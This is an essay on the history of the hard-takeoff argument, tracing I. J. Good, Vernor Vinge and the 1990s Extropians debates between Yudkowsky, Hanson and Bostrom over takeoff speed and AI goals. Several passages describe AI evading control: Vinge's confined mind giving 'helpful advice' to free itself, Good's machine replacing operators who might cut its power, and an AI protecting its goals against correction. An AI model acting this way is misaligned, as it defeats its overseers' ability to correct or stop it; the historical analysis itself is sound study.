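# Hard takeoff and the claim that the first self-improving AI's goals decide the future

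## Self-improving machines before 1998 and the four premises of the argument

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours to weeks, too fast for people to respond. Around the year 2000 a small group of writers, above all the American Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to believe that a hard takeoff was coming and that the goals of the first AI to go through it would decide everyone's future. They debated this mostly on two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. The Extropians list began in 1991. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum LessWrong, many ideas that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public can be traced to that list.

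The mechanism behind a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement. A program that can write software can, in principle, work on its own code. If the changes make it a better programmer, it can make further changes sooner, or make changes it could not make before. A seed AI is a program designed to improve itself in this way, starting below human ability. Its makers have to develop it until its own changes can keep improving it, but they do not have to build a human-level mind by hand.

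*Milestones for GISAI*, a 2001 post to the SL4 list, describes stages on that path. The program first makes unintelligent changes to itself, then makes changes using general intelligence and an understanding of its own design, and then reaches human-level design skill or acquires more hardware. The post uses "hard takeoff" only for a climb that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. This definition doesn't specify a duration, but most people who use the term have a short one in mind. Yudkowsky (1999), for example, told the Extropians that, given a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, it would all be over before anyone had time to panic, though he added, "Or at least that's the idea."

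In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades, and the rest of the world adapts while it happens. Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff* gives two reasons the rise might be this slow. The learning algorithm could need more than the available hardware can supply, or the AI could depend on feedback from the physical world, which arrives only in real time.

A supergoal is a goal that an AI holds for its own sake and from which it derives its other goals. An AI with the supergoal of curing malaria may seek money and laboratory equipment, but only as means, and it will drop either one if it finds a better means. Yudkowsky introduced the term Friendly AI in 2000 for AI designed to benefit people and to stay beneficial as it changes itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI by behaviour, as actions that benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition applies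 to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, however much more advanced it becomes.

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who wanted to use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind. Some of them also became singularitarians. An earlier definition of "singularitarian" covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a "singularity" in human history. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed it to people who thought creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and who worked to bring it about. Yudkowsky told readers of a programming magazine in 2000 that "singularity" had meant a mathematical function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and then infinities again.

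### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway improvement predates these lists. In 1949 lectures that lukeprog quotes, John von Neumann suggested that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, but that above this size each can build a more complex successor, and the process can become "explosive". In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control.

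The British statistician I. J. Good turned this into an argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Whether this led to a Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good thus published the link between runaway self-improvement and the machines' goals almost forty years before the Extropians took it up.

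Good (1965) gave the better-known version six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

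The inference gives a reason to expect each machine to have a better successor, but not to expect the improvements to stay large or the intervals between them to stay short. A series of ever smaller improvements that levels off would satisfy the same premises.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". As Gizmodo noted, writers who quote the passage often omit this proviso and the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building the machine early. Under the proviso, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so the outcome depends on how it is disposed to behave before they control it. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog also reproduces, Good argued that being ready to cut the power would not be enough, because the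 machine could recommend operators who had no fear of losing their jobs and later replace them with robots. He wrote that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the event its lasting name, the Singularity. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI.

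Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection can work, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a comparable gap over humans, and they could create even more intelligent machines on a shorter time scale. The forecast that all this would take hours, which readers often credit to Vinge, comes from the novelist Greg Bear, whose fiction Vinge cited for it. Vinge himself wrote of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He returned to the question of pace in 1998 with a set of scenarios.

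Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also doubted that built-in rules of behaviour would work, because rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less able than one without them, and human competition would favour the dangerous version. He thought people had some freedom to set the "initial conditions", since they start the process as a small disturbance starts an avalanche, but he doubted that anyone could tell which conditions were right. Yudkowsky's later programme was in effect an attempt to identify them.

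### The doubling series of 1996

Yudkowsky came to the subject through Vinge. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vinge's story "True Names" from the library, reading a sentence about the point where extrapolation breaks down, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity", which he recommended to "all humans on the planet Earth" when he announced it on 18 November 1996. The essay contained the most explicit model of a runaway that the Extropians had seen.

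The model starts from Moore's law, the observation that computer performance doubles about every two years. Human engineers do the work behind each doubling. Suppose that computers equal to human engineers take over, and that a doubling still costs two years of work. In the passage that Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted from the essay, the clock starts when these human-equivalent computers begin: they need two years for the first doubling. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work, by their own reckoning, take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and "six months later" computing power goes to infinity. That last half-year is the sum of all the remaining intervals, three months plus six weeks and so on. A later version of the essay, whose opening Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied onto her blog, counts from the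 same moment. In full:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and most of the visible change comes at the end. The machines think at four times human speed a year before the limit and at 128 times human speed a week before it.

The finite sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes *g* times as much work as the one before it, the calendar intervals shrink by a factor of *g*/2 rather than 1/2, and the total is 4/(2 − *g*) years as long as *g* is below 2. With *g* at 1.5, the limit arrives after eight years. With *g* at exactly 2, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two calendar years and the result is the ordinary Moore's law with no singularity. Above 2, progress slows down. Delays that faster thought cannot shorten also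 matter. If every doubling also needs one week to manufacture a chip, infinitely many doublings take infinitely many weeks, so computing power would never reach infinity. It would still end up doubling roughly every week, which is fast enough for most of the fears about a takeoff.

Robin Hanson, an economist on the Extropians list, had already identified the variable in an exchange two days before the announcement. He pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996) replied with the doubling series, arguing that if computing power goes to infinity, it can outgrow the difficulty of any task, however steeply that difficulty rises. That is a fair answer for every task except making computers faster, which is the task that drives the series. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same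 as smartness, and that the step from two years to two *subjective* years needed an argument.

Another contributor to the list observed that same month that engineers already used ever-faster computers to design the next ones, so the feedback loop was already running and had produced the steady doubling. If better tools had increased engineers' effective effort for decades while the doubling time stayed the same, each doubling must have taken more and more work. Hanson made a similar point in 1998 about the number of researchers in computer hardware, which he said had risen over half a century without a matching gain in the pace of doubling, though he asked whether anyone had figures.

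Yudkowsky did not defend the series as a forecast for long, if he ever had. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, an open letter written ten days after the essay came out, used a doubling time of eighteen months, which brings the total down to three years. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and the three years of the series then lead to his date of about 2025. The same letter called the arguments "totally implausible", too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think. (The later version of the essay gave 2021. Both years have passed without a runaway in computing speed.)

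When Hanson challenged him in September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback. It was also a lower bound of sorts, since it counted gains in speed but not in the quality of thought. He remained confident in the outcome and expected the Singularity between one hour and one year after a transhuman AI existed. The arithmetic of 1996 cannot support that estimate, which needs a separate argument about how an AI would improve its own design.

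### The four premises

Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that originates on Earth. The argument for this conclusion has four premises.

The speed premise is that, past some threshold, an AI quickly becomes superintelligent by improving itself. Good assumed this, Vinge argued for it by analogy, and the doubling series expressed it as a formula.

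The single-leader premise is that the first self-improving AI gains power that nobody else can match. Rapid improvement makes this easier to believe. In the doubling series, a project that starts one month late has reached only 32 times human speed by the time the leader's speed exceeds any limit. People had also reached the idea through other arguments. In 1966, a writer named Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, argued that nations would have to hand their decisions to machines or be dominated by nations that had, until one central authority ruled the Earth. The premise gives this power to the AI, not its makers. Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to expect that the first group to build one would rule everybody else, because forces of that size would treat all humans alike.

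The non-convergence premise is that greater intelligence does not by itself lead an AI to good goals. This was far from obvious to the people involved. Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", which made hurrying seem like a moral duty.

The persistence premise is that an AI keeps its supergoals as it rewrites itself, and that others cannot change them afterwards. Yudkowsky supported the first part with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. A mind able to modify itself precisely would likewise tend to protect the goals it already has. The example does not apply to an early seed AI that alters itself clumsily and cannot foresee what a change will do to its goals. It also does not support the second part, which depends on how much power the AI has over anyone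 who might want to correct it.

If all four premises hold, the future depends on the supergoals that the first seed AI has when it starts improving itself. The conclusion needs each premise. If self-improvement is slow, people have years to notice that an AI's goals are wrong and to change them or build something better, so its initial goals need not decide the future. If there is no single leader, several AIs of similar strength pursue different goals, and the future depends on how they bargain or fight. If intelligence does lead to good goals, every seed AI ends up with the same good goals, whatever its makers chose. If goals do not persist, a well-chosen supergoal may decay as the AI improves itself, or someone may replace a badly chosen one afterward.

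## 1998: the case for a sudden rise in machine intelligence, and Robin Hanson's objections

In September 1998 Hanson ran a discussion of Vinge's Singularity on the Extropians list, starting from comments he had gathered from several writers. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, wrote the comment that drew out the fullest defence of the speed premise. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that AI would reach human level, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists have not yet raised it. He also argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for its experiments to finish and would need help from slower minds.

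Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about how minds work and so had an answer. He had begun to write down every property of a seed AI that affected the answer, and realised that these properties needed a page of their own. That page became *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished design document of about 210 kilobytes that he announced on 7 September. It also contained a first design for an AI's goals. Most of what he told the mailing list about speed comes from this document.

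### Power, efficiency and intelligence

The argument uses three quantities. Power is raw computing speed. Efficiency, which Yudkowsky also called optimization, is how little processing power or memory a program needs to find a given solution in a given time. Intelligence is the ability to do interesting things with code or to invent technologies that quickly yield more computing power. Yudkowsky admitted that intelligence was not well defined and proposed measuring it by particular programming tasks.

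In the short run, the AI's computing power is fixed. It has the machines it runs on, perhaps even the whole internet, but it cannot yet design better chips. It can still rewrite its own code to run more efficiently and use the freed computing power to become more intelligent, which may let it find further savings. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described two possible outcomes. If extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency, the AI has "bottlenecked". If each gain in intelligence brings enough efficiency to sustain the next gain, the AI has passed what he called the Transcend Point.

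Yudkowsky concluded that a seed AI's path would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He told Hanson that progress is either easy or very hard, and that slow improvement happens only when people intervene or add hardware.

Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be architecture, the overall design of the program. An AI that understands its own architecture can give itself new abilities or design a better AI from scratch. Without that understanding, it can only tune the parts it has, and tuning soon stops producing gains. As he put it, running an optimizing compiler on an optimizing compiler "doesn't go to infinity". His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that made discoveries with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply the heuristics to themselves. It improved for a while and then levelled off, which Yudkowsky blamed on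 its inability to program new domains for itself.

He expected AI to keep improving past human level, because an AI with every human ability would have machine abilities too. He imagined Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, combined with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him in 1997. When this combined player wondered how to get a queen to some square, it could examine a million moves in a fraction of a second without conscious effort. An AI could likewise have a built-in sense for code, which human programmers lack, comparable to the human sense for shapes. By the time it matched people at everything else, it would be far better than they are at programming, the one skill that self-improvement needs.

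Yudkowsky also raised an objection to his own argument. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds of any kind tend to get stuck at that level. He answered that humans do not wire their own brains. Genes set up a growth process that does the wiring, and when evolution produces a cleverer ape, it gets no better at producing the next one. A seed AI's gains, however, carry over into its next improvement. He told Hanson that evolution improving humans is "A" optimized by "B", while a seed AI is "C" optimized by "C". This difference makes the lack of a runaway in human evolution weak evidence about AI, but it does not show that a runaway would occur in AI.

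His positive evidence was the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He read the fossil record as showing that species stay the same for very long periods and then change suddenly, as they did with the Cro-Magnons. He argued that if evolution moves in jumps even without feedback, and feedback makes smooth curves steeper, then a self-improving AI should jump even more sharply. He called the result a "self-enhancing rise of the Cro-Magnons".

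### What happens when each gain produces another

Nobody in the exchange used the numbers that follow, but they illustrate why Yudkowsky expected either a halt or a leap. Suppose that an AI's first round of self-improvement raises its ability by one unit, and that each gain makes possible a further gain *k* times as large. The total is then

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{for } k < 1,$$

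and for *k* of 1 or more it has no limit.

| *k* | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

If each improvement is *k* times the size of the one before, the AI's total gain levels off at twice its first step when *k* is 0.5 and at ten times when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is above 1, the gains keep growing without limit. Progress at an even pace requires *k* to stay very close to 1, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

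Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, considered a related sum: the successive gains in intelligence with power held constant, where each gain depends on the level the AI has already reached. He expected the total to be finite. A small total would mean a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. The important question was whether the AI would become intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which he thought would make computing power abundant. He later compared the AI to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer at each rung, so that *k* is the extra reach gained per unit of height. If the next rung is too far away, the climber is stuck until a human gives it a push.

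The simplest problem with the model is that *k* may not stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and falls by 10 percent each round because the remaining improvements are harder to find. The gains grow until the fifth round and then shrink, and the total levels off at just under twenty times the first step. This path also fits Yudkowsky's description of a sharp rise followed by a bottleneck. Whether it ends above or below human ability depends on the size of the first step and how quickly *k* falls.

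The model also has no limit on hardware. In August 1999 a list member named Jeff Davis objected that the last version of a seed AI would have to run on the same machine that was just big enough for the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first version would be so wasteful that its hardware should be ample for a transhuman mind once better code was running on it. He had already argued in 1998 that if people needed a hundred times the brain's computing power to get a crude seed AI working, an AI that reached the brain's efficiency would need only one per cent of its machines to think as well as before. That is a good reason to expect one large jump, if early AIs are in fact that wasteful. Yudkowsky also allowed that human programmers might already be more efficient than the process that wires the brain. The AI might then stay at human level through two or three doublings of computing power, though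 for no more than ten years.

The units also don't mean much. Yudkowsky spoke of AIs going from about five times human intelligence to billions of times. Hanson asked what "X times human" meant, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested measuring a mind by the income it could earn from solving real problems.

### Hanson's three objections

Hanson had been asking since 1996 why progress should speed up if each improvement is harder than the one before. On 8 September 1998 he put three objections to Yudkowsky, all drawn from how intelligence had grown in the past. First, people try the easiest big improvements first, so the work gets harder as they get better at it. Second, growth is social, because a whole economy improves together and no single creature improves itself. Third, big improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from many small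 ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy big improvements when nothing else had.

Hanson later illustrated his objection that the easy improvements come first with an AI that keeps a list of ideas for optimizing itself, each of which either fails or makes it ten per cent better. As the AI improves, it works through each idea faster. But it has already used the best ones, so it has to try more ideas to find one that works, and each takes more work. Yudkowsky welcomed the argument and agreed that it held at any one level of intelligence. But he thought the outcome depended on the succession of levels, where the important steps would be changes of architecture. Hanson answered that a programmer would also try the best architectural ideas first. However, Yudkowsky had meant the levels an AI reaches by improving itself, not the architectures its programmers try. He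 wrote that each time the AI's intelligence jumps, it can draw up a new list of ideas, and that if it cannot, it has hit a bottleneck.

Hanson granted the new lists. But scientists, firms and students also get new ideas as they get better at having them, and in practice this had rarely made growth faster than exponential. By this point the two men agreed about the mechanism. They disagreed about whether an AI's ability would rise faster than the difficulty of its next improvement, which is to say about *k*, and neither had a measurement of it. (Economists later tried to make such measurements for human research.)

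Hanson objected that growth is social. Yudkowsky replied that human progress is steady because people vary in ability. Most researchers are merely competent and a genius comes along every few generations, so neither bottlenecks nor breakthroughs continue indefinitely. He argued that an AI is more like a single person, and asked Hanson to imagine that all physicists had exactly the same ability. They would make no progress on gravity until all of them were Newtons, and then no more until all of them were Einsteins.

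The picture is a good argument for jerky progress, but it is as much an argument against fast progress as for it, since the Newtons are stuck for centuries. It also does not address the economic half of the objection. A seed AI would run on chips that people make and would learn from what they know, so its pace would depend partly on theirs unless it could replace them.

Hanson also attacked the contrast between "A" and "C". He argued that cultures can change themselves by choosing what adults teach the young, so they are "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". Yudkowsky replied that evolution raised human smartness, and smartness sped up culture and population growth, but smartness did not raise itself or make evolution any better. This is convincing if smartness means what a brain can do at birth. Hanson's wider meaning included what people learn and how they organise themselves, and he noted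 that even measured individual intelligence had been rising. No loop of self-improvement had ever existed in Yudkowsky's sense, but in Hanson's sense one had been running for thousands of years without exploding.

**Big wins are rare.** Here Yudkowsky simply disagreed about the facts. He saw the history of AI as a few big wins "in a vast wasteland of useless failures", and named five:

- HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding program built from many small procedures that share their data;
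- David Marr's theory of vision, which builds complex features out of simple ones;
- neural networks;
- Copycat, a program that makes analogies;
- EURISKO.

Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who had read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky wrote the page, with one sentence per insight. He argued that it took years to understand because a big insight can be complex even when it is short, as with the idea behind general relativity, which fits into two sentences. But this example supports Hanson at least as much, because if a student needs years of smaller lessons before the two sentences are any use, much of the student's ability comes from those lessons.

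They also disagreed about EURISKO. Lenat had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of small pieces of everyday knowledge. Hanson asked how Yudkowsky could cite the program and ignore its author's lesson. "Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky answered, and pointed out that Cyc had failed its main goals. That was a fair point against Cyc, but it did not explain why EURISKO, one of the very few programs by 1998 that had worked on their own rules, had levelled off.

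The one exception Yudkowsky had allowed to his pattern was that progress can be gradual when the principles are right but computers are too slow, as in voice recognition. Neural networks, the item on his list that later AI came to depend on, also turned out to fit this exception, since they improved over decades as hardware did.

The evidence from evolution was no more conclusive than the evidence from AI. Yudkowsky cited new work by the biologist H. Allen Orr, in whose model a few large mutations produce much of the adaptation. Hanson noted that the model assumes a sudden change in the environment followed by stability. If the environment merely changes faster at some times than at others, the result is a mix of small and very small gains. Hanson also argued that the arrival of the Cro-Magnons may have raised the rate at which the human population could grow, but their numbers did not multiply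 a hundredfold in a few years. Growth rates had changed suddenly in the past, but levels hardly ever had, and "AI gods in a few weeks" would need a sudden change in level.

### The missing timescale

A gain factor above 1 doesn't determine how long a jump takes, since each round could last a minute or a century. Yudkowsky's main argument about timing was that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a jump were slowed by exactly the amount that made it look gradual to people. He reasoned that computers and brains differ so much in speed that a given model of AI would either achieve everything it could within a few hours or get bogged down for centuries.

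A takeoff lasting between one month and ten years would be less remarkable than it sounds, because that range covers more than a third of a logarithmic scale running from one hour to one century. Delays that faster thought cannot shorten would also slow an AI's progress towards human pace, and Yudkowsky had named people and added hardware as the sources of slow improvement. He conceded that human programmers might be unable to work on anything that happened at a different pace from their own.

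He also argued from differential equations. If *y* is the AI's ability and its rate of improvement depends on *y*, he wrote, then for any reasonable function the curve is "either flat or sharp". This is false as stated. Suppose *y* starts at 1 and improves at the rate *y* to the power *p*. If *p* is ½, *y* reaches 36 after ten units of time. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and *y* reaches about 22,000 in the same time. If *p* is 2, *y* goes to infinity after one unit. Hanson made the general point that growth is slower than exponential if the function that gives each gain bends downward as intelligence rises, and faster if it bends upward, though possibly still slow for a long time. He asked why a strong upward bend was more realistic.

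Yudkowsky proposed that technology grows at a rate that rises exponentially with the level already reached, so that it becomes infinite in a finite time. Hanson replied that substantial growth could still take centuries, depending on the constants. If *y* starts at zero and grows at the rate *a*e^(*by*), it becomes infinite after 1/(*ab*) years. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.001, that takes a thousand years. Within hours Yudkowsky called his equation "just as worthless" as the doubling series of 1996 and said that his main argument was the feedback. But Hanson (1998) had already pointed out in *AI big wins* that feedback was nothing new and that people had been redesigning AI programs for years without any break in the trend.

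When pressed for the source of his confidence, Yudkowsky said that he had designed the system and this was how he thought it would work, which Hanson could not check. In *Professional intuitions*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that when he visualised his design, he saw chances to store and reuse results that could shrink the program to a tenth of its size, and large gains in programming ability from a built-in sense for code. He now thought that no simple model was any good, including his own, and that economists look at limits while AI programmers look at power. He said it was up to Hanson to prove that anything known about ordinary intelligence applied to superintelligence. Hanson replied that if no analogies held, Yudkowsky had no basis for a forecast either: "You can't say it will be fast, slow, purple, sour, or anything else." He added that his own AI credentials matched Yudkowsky's, and that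 a claim about speed has to refer to time.

In one message, Yudkowsky acknowledged the gaps in his forecast by listing the stages he foresaw and drawing a line where his guesses began. Above the line, the AI learns to form symbols, masters its own architecture and proceeds to human intelligence, which can be "easily enhanced". The "sudden snap" to abilities far above human, which made the speed premise alarming, is below the line, so he marked it as a guess.

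By 28 September Hanson was complaining that they were going in circles, and no later reply from him has turned up in the archives. On 25 September he had said that Yudkowsky had given no coherent argument for the claim, though he never said it was false. He was right about the question of speed. Yudkowsky made a good case that a program able to redesign itself need not follow the steady curves of economic history, since those curves average over many people whose brains stay much the same. That argument leaves a sudden rise possible, but it provides no estimate of how likely the rise is, how far it would go or whether it would take days or decades. Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in a longer debate in 2008.

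### Vinge's scenarios

Hanson had wanted a discussion of Vinge's views, and Vinge himself responded on 16 September. He described three possible futures: no singularity, or at least none that anyone can recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. Many different mechanisms could lead to each. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if the route was AI. Intelligence amplification might develop slowly at first and then explosively. The gentlest takeoff would probably come through "Metaman", an idea from a book by Gregory Stock in which people and their machines grow together into one global organism. Vinge recalled someone in a conference audience in 1982 saying that this had already happened centuries ago.

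Vinge then ranked the scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. A "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" came first. A future with no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software, came second. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. He gave no argument for the order or for the speed of the takeoff. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle"), concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast things would go but would not defend them.

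Vinge did not define "fine-grained distribution" either. In his messages that month, he described computing systems made of many processes spread over a network, and he imagined scaling them up until some individual processes were at least as powerful as a human mind. He expected this to do "weird things" to the idea of a lasting self. His favourite scenario was therefore at least as fast as Yudkowsky's, but it had no lone seed AI. If intelligence arises across a whole network, there may be no first AI to gain power over the rest, and no single team of programmers who could write its supergoals.

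## 1998 and 1999: why the AI's goals were first left to the AI

Yudkowsky believed in a hard takeoff throughout 1998 and 1999, but he thought programmers should not choose the AI's goals. He expected the first superintelligence to be far beyond human control. But he thought a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find the right goals, if any existed, and that goals imposed by its makers would not survive its redesign of itself. He therefore doubted the non-convergence premise and the persistence premise.

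Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* had sections titled "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", the second referring to the built-in rules that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. The directive was that programmers must never let "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. Damien Broderick, a science fiction writer on the Extropians list, objected that no limited mind can know in advance what another intelligence will regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky answered that it would be suicidal to take this as permission for "coercions", his word for rules that people force on an AI without support from its own reasoning.

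Another list member, Michael Lorrey, proposed a single rule: the AI should choose whatever best serves its own long-term rational self-interest. He expected that an AI following this rule would treat others decently. Yudkowsky replied that this rule was also a coercion and would drive the AI insane. He said there should be no basic rules, "not even to serve the truth", and the AI would have to guess what to do. When Lorrey insisted that it must have at least one primary goal, Yudkowsky agreed that it might, but said the programmer did not have to force one on it. He said he was speaking as a programmer, not as a moral philosopher, and that imposed rules would not work and would do great damage if tried.

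### Acting without built-in goals

The interim goal system was his account of where an AI's goals would come from if nobody supplied them. Yudkowsky explained the steps to Bostrom in February 1999. A reasoning program starts with no goals and considers two hypotheses. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of exactly zero. The program does not know the probability *p* of the first hypothesis. If the second is true, all choices are equally good, so it gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. In symbols that he did not use, the expected advantage of action *a* over action *b* is

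$$p\,[V(a)-V(b)] + (1-p)\cdot 0,$$

where *V* is the value of an action if some goal does matter. As long as *p* is above zero, its size does not affect which action comes out ahead. The AI can therefore act as if some goal has value without believing that one does.

The AI now has a goal, G, whose content it does not know. To choose a particular action based on G, it needs general knowledge. For example, it may know that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so thinking about G is worthwhile. It may also have evidence about what G is likely to be. Yudkowsky thought that experiencing joy was more likely to be good than experiencing pain, and that higher intelligence was more likely to lead to the best future. In his original design, the AI's first aim came from the advantage a superintelligence would have over existing minds.

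Such goals are "interim" because the AI holds them only until it learns which goals, if any, are correct. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky predicted that a superintelligence would eventually replace them with "External" goals, which it would know to be correct. He gave an 85 per cent chance that there is a level of intelligence at which logical goals are certain to displace arbitrary ones. If the AI instead became certain that all goals had zero value, the interim goal system would collapse and the AI would stop acting.

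Yudkowsky did not promise that the correct goals would be good for people. He wrote that the outcome depended on whether superintelligences would still need to use resources efficiently, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. He thought everyone would die if superintelligences needed the atoms and did not value humans. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question and said he had no idea what the answers were. When the list member Hal Finney asked him whether an objective morality existed, he said he did not know and that it would take superintelligence to find out.

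Bostrom restated the reasoning in plainer terms and raised two objections. First, an agent that knows nothing about objective values cannot tell whether looking for them is a good idea, because the search itself might have "horribly negative utility". The formula supports this objection, since it removes the need to know *p* but still requires some estimate of *V*. Yudkowsky's estimates about joy and intelligence would provide one, but they are moral guesses, and somebody has to supply either the guesses or the methods that produce them.

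Bostrom's second objection was that a rational agent acts on the preferences it already has. Someone who would rather play computer games than look for objective values is not making a mistake in reasoning. Similarly, an AI that believes a goal is valuable will not pursue it unless it is designed to act on such beliefs. A programmer who designs it that way has given it something very like a supergoal of doing whatever is objectively right.

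### The exchange with Bostrom in December 1998

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, had started arguing with Yudkowsky about this two months earlier. Yudkowsky had argued on the list that uncertainty about morality led to a duty to cause a Singularity. The argument assumed, among other things, that nobody knew what the objective morality was. On 4 December Bostrom denied this, replying that people may not know the moral facts in detail, but nearly everyone knows that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people know some simple moral truths, he argued, they can weigh them against speed. He was fairly sure that if delaying the Singularity by one year would dramatically improve everyone's chance of surviving it, the right thing to do would be to wait.

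Yudkowsky replied the same day that he was not certain even that torture was wrong, though he put the probability that it was "not right" at 90 per cent or more and would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He mainly argued that nobody had to decide in advance how much survival mattered. The superintelligences would preserve people if that really was the moral thing to do, because the same reasoning would bind them. If the reasoning was wrong, it would not and should not bind them. He acknowledged that if morality did not bind them at all, "we have a REAL problem", but he knew no way to find out except by trying.

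Bostrom considered this possibility. He doubted that being superintelligent implies being moral, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but whether it would be motivated to act on that knowledge depended on how much weight it gave to moral considerations. From this non-convergence premise, he concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably tied to a moral system that places great value on human survival. Yudkowsky later reached the same conclusion.

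On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if an AI can recognise good and bad for itself, its judgement may conflict with the values people gave it, and it might try to remove the source of the conflict. He also doubted that anyone could foresee what a built-in value would lead to. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined that an AI with too rigid a definition would keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to change themselves even enough to relieve their boredom.

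His broader objection was to the whole path that an AI would follow from such a start:

> Any errors we make in the initial formulation will either cancel out or amplify.

The AI makes the correct moral choices if the errors cancel out, but if they build up, the result is positive feedback "into intelligence and insanity", leading to either a world of mad genies or a hell beyond imagination. Where the alternative was extermination, he gave coercions a 1 per cent chance of producing a paradise. People would also have to give up enhancing their own intelligence or accept the same coercions, and making those last in humans would divide the probability by another hundred. He concluded that programmers should make the AI look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set.

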